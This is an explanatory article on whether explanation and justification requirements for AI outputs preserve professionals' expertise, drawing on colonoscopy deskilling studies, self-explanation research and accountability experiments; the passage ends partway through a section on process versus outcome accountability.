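# Does having to explain or justify AI outputs preserve human expertise?

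## What an explanation requirement asks, and what expertise it might preserve

An explanation requirement is a rule or an interface that requires reasons for the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The reasons may have to come from the system itself or from the person using it, who must explain or justify the answer before acting on it. Some laws and workplace rules now require users to give these reasons in writing. Both kinds of requirement respond to a worry that professionals who work with a capable system may stop checking its answers and, after some years, may no longer be able to check them.

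In a hypothetical colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera, a physician finds a small polyp. Software connected to the camera labels the polyp harmless and recommends leaving it in place. Her hospital requires her to type a reason before accepting the recommendation, so she looks at the surface again, writes that the polyp is tiny, pale and without visible blood vessels, and leaves it in place. Small changes to this case illustrate quite different things people mean by "explanation".

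### Who gives the reasons, and when

Suppose first that the hospital asks nothing of the physician and requires the software to supply the grounds. The software might outline the patch of tissue that drove its label, or print a sentence about the vessel pattern. Reasons, highlights or other grounds that a system shows for its own output are called a machine explanation. The hospital's requirement is met whether the physician studies the explanation or ignores it. A good explanation can reduce the time and effort she needs to check whether the output is right, but an explanation can also mislead her. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, warns that the fluency of reasons written by language models can make wrong outputs look credible.

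A user justification is a reason the user must give for accepting or rejecting the output. The timing matters a good deal. If the software withholds its label until she has recorded her own judgement and her reasons for it, she cannot copy the software's answer. Researchers class this as cognitive forcing, a step in the interface at the moment of decision that is meant to make the user think.

If she writes her reason after the label has appeared, as in the invented hospital, she already knows what conclusion it has to support. She may look again and change her mind, or she may type whatever fits. Requiring a written reason only when a physician overrules the software makes agreeing quicker, while requiring one only for agreement does the opposite. Either rule pushes physicians toward the quicker option, even if the hospital meant only to make them careful.

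Teach-back is stricter because the user must explain an output correctly in her own words before the system lets her use it. Researchers have tried this in a programming experiment. A person or a program has to mark the explanation, whereas a justification form will usually accept any text. Teach-back checks whether the user understands the output, but only indirectly whether the output is true. The physician could explain perfectly why the software classed the polyp as harmless, and the polyp could still be dangerous.

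### Four things a requirement might improve

People who defend explanation requirements tend to say that these requirements keep humans "in the loop" or "thinking". Those phrases cover at least four outcomes, and a requirement can improve one while leaving another unchanged or making it worse.

Engagement is whether the person thinks about the case at all. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they infer it from how long she spent on the case, which sources she opened, where she looked, what reasons she wrote, and how much effort she says she made. Each measure is easy to misread. For example, she may have paused to take a phone call or pasted in reasons she wrote the week before.

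Quality of reliance is whether a person follows the machine when it is right and departs from it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how experimenters measure this. Overreliance is accepting wrong AI advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Both differ from trust, which is an attitude that people report on a questionnaire, because a person can distrust a system and still follow it. They also differ from agreement, because counting how often people go along with the machine does not separate sensible agreement from blind agreement. To measure quality of reliance, the experimenter has to know which outputs are correct. Most of the experiments in the review also worked in steps, so that the experimenter could see how the advice affected the person's answer. Of the 22 studies reviewed, 20 used novices and only two used people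 with knowledge of the field or of AI, so the results are much weaker evidence about what happens to an expert than about how people treat advice.

Assisted performance is how well a person does with the AI available, such as the share of cases she gets right or the share of polyps she finds. Employers see this in daily work. Unaided performance is how well she does once the AI is taken away, and this is the outcome that "preserve" refers to. Most experiments are too short to measure it. De Jong observes that most studies of AI-assisted decisions run within a single session and measure accuracy, reliance and trust straight after the intervention, which leaves open whether any effect lasts.

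He adds that a professional who reflects only when prompted may not be building a habit of reflection, and that repeated prompts may lose their effect as people learn to answer them without thinking. A fair test of unaided performance would then have to remove the box for entering reasons as well as the AI.

### Why fewer accepted errors need not mean better decisions

A small calculation shows how quality of reliance and assisted performance come apart. Take 100 cases with two possible answers each, so that whoever rejects a wrong output lands on the right one. The AI is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20. A user without any explanation requirement accepts 18 of the 20 errors and rejects 4 of the 80 right answers. She therefore gets 76 cases right by following the machine and 2 by overruling it, 78 in all. (The AI alone would have scored 80, so her supervision costs two cases.)

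Her employer now requires her to justify her decisions. She accepts only 12 of the errors, and she rejects 10 of the right answers.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors accepted (of 20) | 18 | 12 |
| AI errors caught (of 20) | 2 | 8 |
| Right answers rejected (of 80) | 4 | 10 |
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 70 |
| Cases decided correctly (of 100) | 78 | 78 |

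Overreliance has dropped by a third, so a study that measured only overreliance would show an improvement. But her accuracy has not changed, because in catching six more errors she also rejected six good answers.

The same calculation works for any numbers. If *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, *o* the share of its errors that the user accepts, and *u* the share of its right answers that she rejects, her accuracy is *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*). In the example, *o* falls from 90% to 60%, which raises accuracy by 0.2 × 30 = 6 points, while *u* rises from 5% to 12.5%, which lowers it by 0.8 × 7.5 = 6 points. When the AI is right 80% of the time, one point of underreliance lowers accuracy as much as four points of overreliance. When it is right 95% of the time, the ratio is nineteen to one. So as the AI improves, a rule that makes people somewhat more suspicious of all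 its answers becomes harder to justify on accuracy, even if it still reduces the number of errors they accept.

The rule made the user better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Before it, she accepted 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. Afterwards she accepted 87.5% and 60%. Her total number of correct decisions stayed the same because right answers are so much more common. Whether the change is a gain depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If an accepted error is a missed cancer and a needless rejection is an extra biopsy, the hospital may gladly accept six extra biopsies to avoid six missed cancers. If needless rejections do more harm than accepted errors, the rule has made things worse.

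The table also doesn't show how well she could do alone. She might score 85 without the AI, or 60, and that score might be rising or falling over time. The only way to find out is to have her work with the system switched off.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

A poor score without AI could have two causes. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, use "deskilling" only for the loss of a competence, typically through less practice. They use "upskilling inhibition" when someone, often a trainee, never gets the chance to develop the competence because the system keeps supplying the solutions.

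Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, an article from June 2026, describes one case of people losing skills and another of people learning less in the first place. In the first, Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who studies information systems, published research in 2018 on accountants who had worked with an automated accounting system, not an AI one, for more than a decade. When they no longer had the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. In the second, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then a quiz on what they had learnt from it. The engineers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. Because the quiz measured unaided knowledge directly after the task, the assisted engineers' lower score reflects less learning, not forgetting.

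Testing whether a requirement prevents the loss of a skill is different from testing whether it prevents a failure to learn one. Showing loss requires a measurement from before the AI arrived, while showing a failure to learn requires a comparison group that learned without the AI, because a trainee starts with a low score and may improve even if she learns less than she otherwise would have. The requirement may also affect the two groups differently. An experienced physician who has to write down her reasons can draw on what she knows, and the writing may serve as practice. A trainee may not have reasons to draw on yet, so the rule would have to teach her something, which is harder. If she can copy the AI's explanation, it will probably teach her very little.

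### The colonoscopy study

The best-known measurement of skill loss among professionals comes from Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured doctors' performance without AI by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer, and doctors with higher detection rates prevent more cancers.

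Four centres began using polyp-detecting software between late November and mid-December 2021. The software then switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software was introduced, to give everyone time to get used to it. They then compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

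Before the software was introduced, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). When the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and the reason for the examination, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more worrying, was almost the same in both periods.

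On days with the software, the detection rate was 25.3%. This was about three points higher than on other days after the change, which would suggest a benefit. But it was also about three points lower than in the autumn before the change, although after adjustment that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials have overstated the benefit of such software because the doctors in the unassisted arm had also been using AI and no longer performed as well as they used to.

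It is unclear how much of the fall was due to AI. The date of an examination determined whether the software was used, but the periods before and after were not randomised. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres filled the free capacity from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled to 1,382 in the second period. Doctors with that workload may look less carefully. The time they spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera would help to test this, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on it. The second period also had more men, which should have raised the detection rate, and a median age three years lower, which should have reduced it. The analysis adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients. The largest falls were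 at the two centres with the highest initial rates, a pattern that regression to the mean would produce even if AI had no effect.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The lead researchers seem to agree, since they called the work hypothesis-generating in a later reply to letters in the journal.

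Even if AI caused the whole drop, "lost skill" may be the wrong description. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that doctors who are used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a lapse of effort, and it might pass. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before the AI, with it, and after its removal. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. Between the first and last phases, this rate went from 28.3% to 27.2% among the six experienced doctors and from 31.9% to 36.3% among the seven inexperienced ones. Neither change was statistically significant once the researchers had allowed for differences between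 doctors and patients.

The two teams, which shared one researcher, Yuichi Mori, tested doctors under different conditions. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they were measured without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues infer that the decline may be temporary and may disappear once the AI is gone, which fits slack attention better than lost ability. Their trial also has weaknesses. The doctors estimated polyp size by eye, and several of the inexperienced ones did few examinations in the last phase. By then, the inexperienced group was on average almost two years into the study, long enough to improve for unrelated reasons. The interval around the result for experienced doctors also leaves room for a modest fall. On present evidence, the Polish finding is a warning that deserves a proper trial, but it would be rash to cite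 the six points as the effect of using AI.

Neither team tested an explanation requirement. The Polish software marked a spot on the screen, and Budzyń and colleagues mention explainable AI and cognitive forcing only as remedies for future studies to examine. It isn't obvious that requiring doctors to give reasons would help with the skill that declined, which was finding growths that no machine had pointed out. A doctor who must justify her verdict on a polyp the software has already found practices judging polyps but not searching for them.

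Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more direct remedy in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the study. They recommend regular work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. They also want interfaces to show the visual basis of each cue. But they think some of the change may be skill reallocation, in which doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and turn their attention elsewhere. They consider this harmless as long as institutions preserve the abilities that people need when the tool fails or misleads.

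Measurements of this kind are rare. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on skill retention only in the Polish study. Natali and colleagues collected 22 medical publications on deskilling, all of them interview studies, reviews, essays or opinion pieces, so much of that literature is about what people expect to happen.

### What workers can report about themselves

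In March 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors, 152 nurses and 254 patients in the United States, recruited through online panels. The results appear in Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026). Wolters Kluwer sells information and software to clinicians, so it has an interest in which tools they trust. When asked how concerned they were about deskilling, 77% of the doctors and 70% of the nurses expressed concern.

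The question, as Wolters Kluwer prints it, doesn't specify whose skills are at stake, although Scientific American reported these figures as the share of clinicians who worry about losing their own. A doctor may well answer yes while thinking of residents, and the 68% of patients who were also concerned were presumably thinking of their doctors' skills. The survey is evidence that concern about deskilling is widespread among American clinicians, but 74% of the doctors still use AI at work at least once a week, up from 38% a year earlier.

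Self-reports are reliable for things people know about themselves, such as what they use and what they want, but much less reliable for skill. Natali and colleagues describe deskilling as gradual and often imperceptible, so people may fail to report it. AI may also distort the judgement that a survey relies on. De Jong cites an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which language models improved people's performance on a task but left them overconfident about their own accuracy.

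That should affect how one reads two other figures from the clinicians. Some 77% said they verify AI outputs, and 73% were somewhat or very confident that they could tell whether an answer was clinically valid without consulting an outside source. The first is a report of engagement and the second a prediction of unaided performance. To test either, Ipsos would have had to show the clinicians answers with known errors and count how many they caught.

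About half of the clinicians also wanted a requirement that AI show the detailed reasoning behind its responses, and 72% of the doctors and 59% of the nurses wanted to see citations and sources within their workflow. These are requests for machine explanations, but they don't show whether clinicians would catch more errors if they could see the reasoning.

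## How explaining builds knowledge, and when it fails

The clinicians in the Ipsos survey wanted the machine to do the explaining, whereas psychologists who study learning have mostly studied what happens when the learner does it. In self-explanation, as they call it, a learner works out in her own words why a step or a solution is right. They usually find that she learns more this way than by only reading. Almost all of their experiments measured what students knew soon after a lesson, so they are direct evidence about how people acquire knowledge but only indirect evidence about whether experts keep it.

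This work began in 1989, when Michelene Chi and her colleagues had eight college students read part of a physics textbook and then say aloud whatever they understood from three worked examples. Like most worked examples, these listed the steps without giving reasons for them. *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) reports that the four students who later solved the most problems (82% correct on average) had offered 15.3 explanations per example, while the other four (46% correct) had offered 2.8. This became known as the self-explanation effect. Because the researchers hadn't made any of the students explain, the result might only have meant that stronger students explain more.

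The 1994 experiment addressed that doubt by prompting only some of the students to explain. Twenty-four American eighth-graders read a 101-sentence passage about the circulation of the blood. Fourteen had to explain each sentence after reading it, and ten read the whole passage twice. Between tests taken before and after the reading, the explainers' scores rose by 32 percentage points and the rereaders' by 22. On the harder questions, which required inferences that the passage did not state, the explainers gained 22.6 points and the rereaders 12.5. The explainers with the highest school test scores and those with the lowest both gained about 30 points.

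Some of that advantage probably came from longer study and from the experimenter's prompts. Chi and colleagues had meant the second reading to even out the study time, but the explainers spent two hours and five minutes on the passage and the rereaders spent one hour and six minutes. The experimenter also stopped the explainers at 22 places to ask what a part of the system was for, and many of the harder questions depended on knowing that.

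### What happens when someone explains

In recordings, the explainers filled in steps that the text had left out, which may be how explaining teaches. Every textbook leaves out steps, because stating every connection would make it too long. One sentence in the passage said that the septum, a wall inside the heart, divides it into two sides. The next said that the right side pumps blood to the lungs and the left side to the rest of the body. One girl concluded that the septum keeps the two streams of blood from mixing, which neither sentence had stated. In the physics study, the textbook supplied only 50 to 60% of the rules needed to solve the problems, so the successful students must have constructed the others. *The Content of Self-Explanations*, a follow-up to that study, describes such inferences as completing an otherwise partial understanding of the principles.

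Explaining can also expose a wrong belief and give the learner a chance to notice it. A boy in the 1994 study first thought that blood goes from the lungs straight out to the body. When he read that it returns to the heart first, he explained to the experimenter that the blood gets pumped a second time. He had corrected one connection without rebuilding his whole account. Chi and colleagues think that small, frequent explanations do this better than one complete explanation at the end, because a learner can recite the textbook's whole theory without changing her old one.

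Much of the material came from what the students already knew. About 30% of the explanations connected a new sentence to common sense or background knowledge, and 41% connected it to an earlier sentence. The four students who explained most made an average of 17 links between different topics, and all four ended with a correct picture of the circulation. The four who explained least made an average of three links, and only one of them ended with a correct picture. As in the 1989 study, the students chose how much to explain, so motivation could account for some of the difference.

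The last proposed mechanism is retrieval. In 1978 Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf described the generation effect, which is that people remember a word better if they produced it from a cue than if they only read it. Someone who sees "hot" and "c___" and must produce "cold" will tend to remember "cold" better than someone who saw both words printed. Chi and colleagues consider this broadly consistent with their findings, but their experiment is poor evidence for it, because the students had the passage in front of them while they explained and could consult it during the final test. A person who writes her reasons with the machine's explanation still on the screen is in a similar position, and may retrieve very little from memory.

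About a quarter of the students' explanations were wrong in both this study and the physics study. The errors did no measurable harm to learning, and Chi and colleagues suggest that they may even have helped, because a later sentence in the text would contradict the error and prompt a correction. This depends on the text being right, and a physician who explains an incorrect AI output has no correct text to read next. If she finds a plausible reason for the output, she may be worse off than if she had never looked for one.

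### How much it helps, and compared with what

*Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020), a doctoral thesis, contains the largest summary of this research, a meta-analysis that Bisra and four colleagues first published in 2018. It pooled 69 comparisons, involving 5,917 people, between learners who were prompted or instructed to explain and learners who were not. On average, the explainers scored 0.55 standard deviations higher (*g* = 0.55). If scores follow a bell curve, the average explainer did better than about 71% of the comparison group.

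| Subset of the studies | Comparisons | Effect (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69 | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| Others received no extra explanation | 41 | 0.67 | 0.52 to 0.83 |
| Others received a written explanation | 6 | 0.35 | 0.18 to 0.53 |
| Others used another study technique | 7 | 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.48 |
| Explainers took longer | 16 | 0.72 | 0.49 to 0.96 |
| Both groups took equally long | 5 | 0.41 | 0.17 to 0.65 |
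| Prompt asked for a concept's meaning | 13 | 0.87 | 0.56 to 1.18 |
| Prompt asked for reasons for a choice | 20 | 0.42 | 0.26 to 0.57 |
| Prompt asked about one's own planning or performance | 3 | 0.19 | −0.07 to 0.46 |
| Learners in professional programmes | 4 | 0.68 | 0.11 to 1.25 |

For explanation requirements, the effect size of 0.35 matters more than the 0.55 because it compares explaining with reading a supplied explanation. Explaining might help only because it adds information, which a learner could get equally well by reading. Researchers call this the coverage hypothesis. Six studies tested it directly by giving the comparison group a scripted explanation, and the learners who explained still did better. Producing an explanation therefore seems to teach more than reading one, but the advantage is about half as large as the advantage over receiving no explanation, and it rests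 on 573 people. The individual studies that Bisra discusses also disagree. In one, learners drew better inferences from supplied explanations than from their own. In another, by Cho and Jonassen, the two worked equally well, and the best results came from learners who wrote an explanation and then compared it with a supplied one.

Explaining may help partly because it takes extra time, but most of the studies did not report how long each group took. The effect was 0.72 where explainers took longer and 0.41 where the times were equal, although the difference could be due to chance. In one experiment with schoolchildren, researchers gave the comparison group extra mathematics problems to fill the time the other group spent explaining, and both groups learned about the same amount. A hospital might reasonably ask whether a physician should spend ten minutes explaining the software's answers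 or working through a few cases without it.

The kind of prompt seems to make some difference. Prompts to justify a choice or decision, which are the closest to a user justification, had a smaller effect than average. Prompts to define or elaborate a concept had the largest effect, and prompts to reflect on one's own performance had no detectable effect. When Bisra's team compared the categories pair by pair, only the difference between those last two was statistically significant, so the results don't establish that asking for justifications is a poor way to teach. Learners who picked an explanation from a list also showed no detectable benefit. That is discouraging for workplace forms with a drop-down menu of reasons, but only two studies tested it. In the thesis's own experiment, with 126 people recruited online, a general prompt to explain improved answers to short questions about a text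 more than prompts written for that text did, but the groups' free recall did not differ.

None of this establishes that the benefit lasts. The learning activity took less than half an hour in 17 of the 69 comparisons and more than two hours in only six. A separate meta-analysis, *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017), found small to moderate gains straight after the lesson, but much more limited evidence that learners retained them.

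### The feeling of understanding

People usually decide whether to check an answer partly by how well they think they understand it. Their sense of understanding is unreliable, particularly about how things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002. Participants rated from one to seven how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of these items worked, answered a question that depended on knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

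People are much less prone to this overconfidence with other kinds of knowledge. Mills and Keil (2004) point out in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* that adults judge quite accurately how well they know a procedure, a story or a fact. This suggests that an experienced AI user may know well which menus to open and what the software usually recommends, but mistake that familiarity for knowledge of why the recommendation is correct.

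The illusion of understanding may come from confusion about the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people who hear "How does this work?" may answer the easier question of how to operate the thing. If so, they may be right about the question they thought they were answering, and a clearer question would remove some of the apparent overconfidence without anyone having to write an explanation. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things. An explanation prompt may therefore fail to reveal which output a user has not understood, and may just make her less sure of everything, including outputs she should accept.

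These experiments measured self-rated understanding, and lower ratings need not lead to different decisions. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people who tried to explain how a political policy would work became less extreme in their views of it. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists two papers, from 2021 and 2023, that tried and failed to repeat this result. Participants in the 2021 replications did rate their understanding lower after explaining, but they kept their views. These failures concern political attitudes and do not cast doubt on the illusion of understanding itself. Still, they are a reason to doubt that a user who finds she cannot explain an output will reject it, or even check it.

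Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that writing code by hand naturally tests understanding, because a programmer who does not understand a system will generally fail to change it successfully. When AI writes the change and it passes the automated tests, she can approve it while sincerely but wrongly believing that she understands it. This is an opinion essay without data, but the reasoning is plausible and is probably the best argument for teach-back, which would restore the test of understanding that AI removes. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* raises the related possibility that people feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI, so this illusion of knowledge may grow as answers become easier to obtain.

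### When explaining does harm

People who explain a case look for a pattern that makes sense of it. In 2013, Joseph Williams, Tania Lombrozo and Bob Rehder tested what happens when the pattern is imperfect. Participants learned to sort artefacts into categories in one experiment and people in another, and some had to explain why items belonged where they did. When a broad rule fitted most items but had exceptions, explaining made learning worse. The explainers overgeneralised, favouring the broad rule over the exceptions.

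The errors of a good AI system are exceptions of this kind. Suppose a physician explains 95 correct labels in a row and concludes that the software is always right about small, pale polyps. The software may then mislabel the 96th, a small, pale polyp that is dangerous. This is an extrapolation, since Williams and colleagues did not test people working with AI, but it conflicts with the common assumption that more explaining always makes people more vigilant.

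Giving reasons can also spoil judgements that people make well without them. In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students rate brands of strawberry jam and compared the ratings with those of experts. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who simply rated the jams. In a second study, 243 students considered which courses to take. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course, and both exercises moved their choices away from expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler argue that analysing reasons draws attention to suboptimal criteria, which people then use to decide, and that evaluating many attributes makes the options look more alike.

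Agreement with experts is arguably a strange standard for jam, since a student is entitled to her own taste. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) used people's own satisfaction instead. Participants chose a poster to take home, and those who had thought about their reasons chose different kinds of poster and were less satisfied with them some weeks later. Expert agreement is easier to defend as a standard in medicine, because whether a polyp is dangerous is not a matter of taste, but that difference also makes it uncertain how far these results carry over. A physician trained to look at vessel patterns has validated criteria, whereas a student asked why she likes a jam may have to invent some.

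Recognising faces is a closer parallel to an endoscopist's work, since people do it without being able to say how. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed participants a video of a bank robbery. Those who then described the robber were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than those who had done an unrelated verbal task, an effect called verbal overshadowing. Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in a *Registered replication report*, repeated the experiment in many laboratories with a plan fixed in advance. The loss was 4 percentage points when participants described the robber immediately after the video, and 16 when they did so 20 minutes later. The effect is therefore real but smaller than first reported, and it depends heavily on timing. These experiments tested a single act of recognition within one session, so they do not show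 that a doctor who describes what she sees will gradually become worse at recognising it.

### Reasons that are not the real ones

Explanation requirements are often also meant to record why somebody acted as they did. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson cast doubt on such records in 1977. In one demonstration, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings, laid out in a row, was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, they talked about the quality of the stockings. None mentioned position, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.

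Nisbett and Wilson overstated their case when they concluded that people have little or no access to the processes behind their judgements and give a plausible account instead. Psychologists call this confabulation, and it involves no intention to deceive. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, a review ten years later objected to how they had used the word "process", and Wilson conceded in 2002 that the claims had gone too far. More recent research suggests that people have somewhat more insight. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* notes that people are often more confident in their better choices, which would be odd if they had no insight into how they made them.

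A written justification is weak evidence of what caused a decision. A physician may accept a label because she is tired and the software is usually right, and then sincerely write that the polyp had no visible vessels. An auditor who reads the note learns little about her fatigue. The note may still be a good argument for leaving the polyp in place, and if she had to look again to write it, she checked something she might otherwise have skipped. Requiring a justification can therefore prompt a physician to look again without accurately recording why she made the decision, or the reverse.

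### From students to experts

These students differ considerably from a doctor who has performed 2,000 colonoscopies. Of the 69 comparisons in the Bisra meta-analysis, 42 used undergraduates and 23 used schoolchildren. The remaining four used students in professional programmes, and although their average effect was large, the interval around it runs from almost nothing to more than twice the overall average. All 69 comparisons gave people something to learn, so the meta-analysis does not estimate what explaining does for someone who already has the skill and is in danger of losing it.

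The mechanisms suggest that experts would gain less from explaining in some respects. Explaining helps students largely by supplying steps they lack, and experts lack fewer of them. Much of an expert's skill may also be fast recognition, built up over thousands of cases, which she could describe only roughly. Describing it would give her more practice at talking about the skill than at using it.

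But experts have gaps in their understanding too. Researchers have found the illusion of explanatory depth in expert adults as well as novices, and *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) cites views that scientists' explanatory understanding may not be so different from the coarse and patchy understanding of lay people. An experienced doctor who tries to explain a recommendation might well discover that she no longer remembers why a guideline uses one size threshold and not another. If she has to recall the reason from memory, she gets some practice at recalling it. This is the most promising way explaining could preserve expertise, but for now it is an inference from studies of learning.

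If the theory is right, it also implies that an explanation requirement can work only when people produce their own explanations. Someone who copies or lightly edits a machine's explanation has mostly done what the comparison groups did when they read a supplied one. Writing an explanation first and then seeing the machine's reasons would be closer to the arrangement that worked best for Cho and Jonassen.

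Someone or something also has to check the explanation, because outside a textbook learners can't compare it with the next sentence. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues found larger immediate gains when learners had support in producing good explanations. Bisra's team excluded studies that combined explaining with feedback, so the 0.55 doesn't measure how much checking would add. Checking is also hard to automate. In *ExplainRoute*, Gai, Zhang and Huang (2026) had a language model classify learners' explanations of lines of Java code as incorrect, partial, adequate or uncertain, and compared its labels with categories derived from experts' scores for 443 explanations. The model scored 0.238 on a scale where 1 is perfect, about the same as simpler versions of the tutor that had no separate step for diagnosing the learner. A stronger model might do better, and the experts' scores measured similarity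 to an expert's explanation, so a correct explanation in unusual words could count as wrong.

Finally, the explanation has to exercise the skill the employer wants to keep. Justifying a judgment about a polyp doesn't give a doctor practice in finding polyps, and explaining a function the AI wrote gives a programmer practice in reading code but not in writing it.

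## Experiments on telling people they must justify their decisions

Expecting to have to justify a decision to others can change the decision itself. A physician who knows she will have to justify leaving a polyp in place may look at it more carefully from the start, or she may choose whichever answer will be easiest to defend. Psychologists call this expectation accountability. Most of their experiments on it involved no machine, and they measured how people reasoned, how accurate they were and how confident they felt. The experiments are therefore evidence about engagement and the quality of decisions, but only remote evidence about whether people keep their skills.

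### Why the audience and the timing matter

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind much of this research, assumes that people avoid mental effort when they can. People who know what their audience thinks can save effort by agreeing with it. If they don't know, they have to imagine what a critic might object to, so they may find the weak points in their own view first. Tetlock calls this preemptive self-criticism. People who have already taken a position mostly look for arguments in its favour, which he calls defensive bolstering.

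*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested these predictions with 325 participants and four disputed policies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants believed their answers were anonymous. Others expected to justify their opinions in a recorded conversation with another participant, whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Some wrote down their thoughts on each policy before rating it, and others did so afterwards.

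Two scorers then rated the thoughts from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, which is how many sides of a question a person recognises and how well she connects them. A participant who called the death penalty barbaric and could not see why anyone disagreed scored 1. One who was torn between disgust at some crimes and fear of executing an innocent person scored 3.

| Whom the participant expected to face | Complexity, thoughts written before rating | Complexity, thoughts written after rating |
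|---|---|---|
| No one | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Accountability reliably made thinking more complex only among people who didn't know the views of the person they expected to answer to and hadn't yet committed themselves. Among people who had already rated the policies, those who expected to justify their ratings wrote simpler thoughts than those who were anonymous.

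It would be natural to conclude that people need advance notice of having to justify themselves, but everyone in the accountable groups had that notice before giving an opinion. The groups differed in whether they worked through their thoughts before or after committing to an answer. A physician who accepts the software's label and then fills in the box for reasons resembles the people in the right-hand column, even if she has filled in the same box a thousand times and always knew it was coming. (She may have thought carefully before accepting the label. The experiment recorded only what people wrote, and those who wrote afterwards may have had better thoughts while deciding.)

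The benefit was also modest, as an average of 2.05 is still well below the score for seeing two sides of a question. The scores measured complexity rather than accuracy, which couldn't be checked because the policy questions had no correct answers. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock discussed the same measure applied to presidents, whose speeches score higher when they contain many qualifiers such as "however" and "although". A physician could score well by hedging and still misjudge a polyp.

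Participants who knew the other person's views and wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies shifted towards those views. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers are more liberal, they averaged 5.49 when they expected to face a liberal and 4.37 when they expected a conservative, compared with 4.80 for the anonymous group. Participants who rated the policies first did not shift reliably. Tetlock and colleagues took this to mean that the shift came from a real effort to imagine the other side's case rather than an automatic reflex.

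*Do the Right Thing* reports a similar effect in an experiment in which account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to, rather than the most accurate information. If a hospital's management has paid for diagnostic software and praises it often, physicians there know that agreeing with the software will need the least defending.

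*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces biases, when it amplifies them and when it has no effect. It is most likely to reduce bias when people learn of it before forming an opinion, don't know what their audience believes, and expect the audience to care about how they reached the decision. An ordinary form for recording reasons can easily meet none of these conditions, because the user sees the machine's answer first, can guess what the organisation prefers, and may suspect that nobody will read the form unless something goes wrong.

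### Answering for the reasoning or for the result

Process accountability means expecting to justify how one reached a decision, while outcome accountability means expecting to answer for how the decision turned out. A hospital holds a physician accountable for process when it reviews her reasons for leaving polyps in place, and for outcomes when it counts the cancers she missed.

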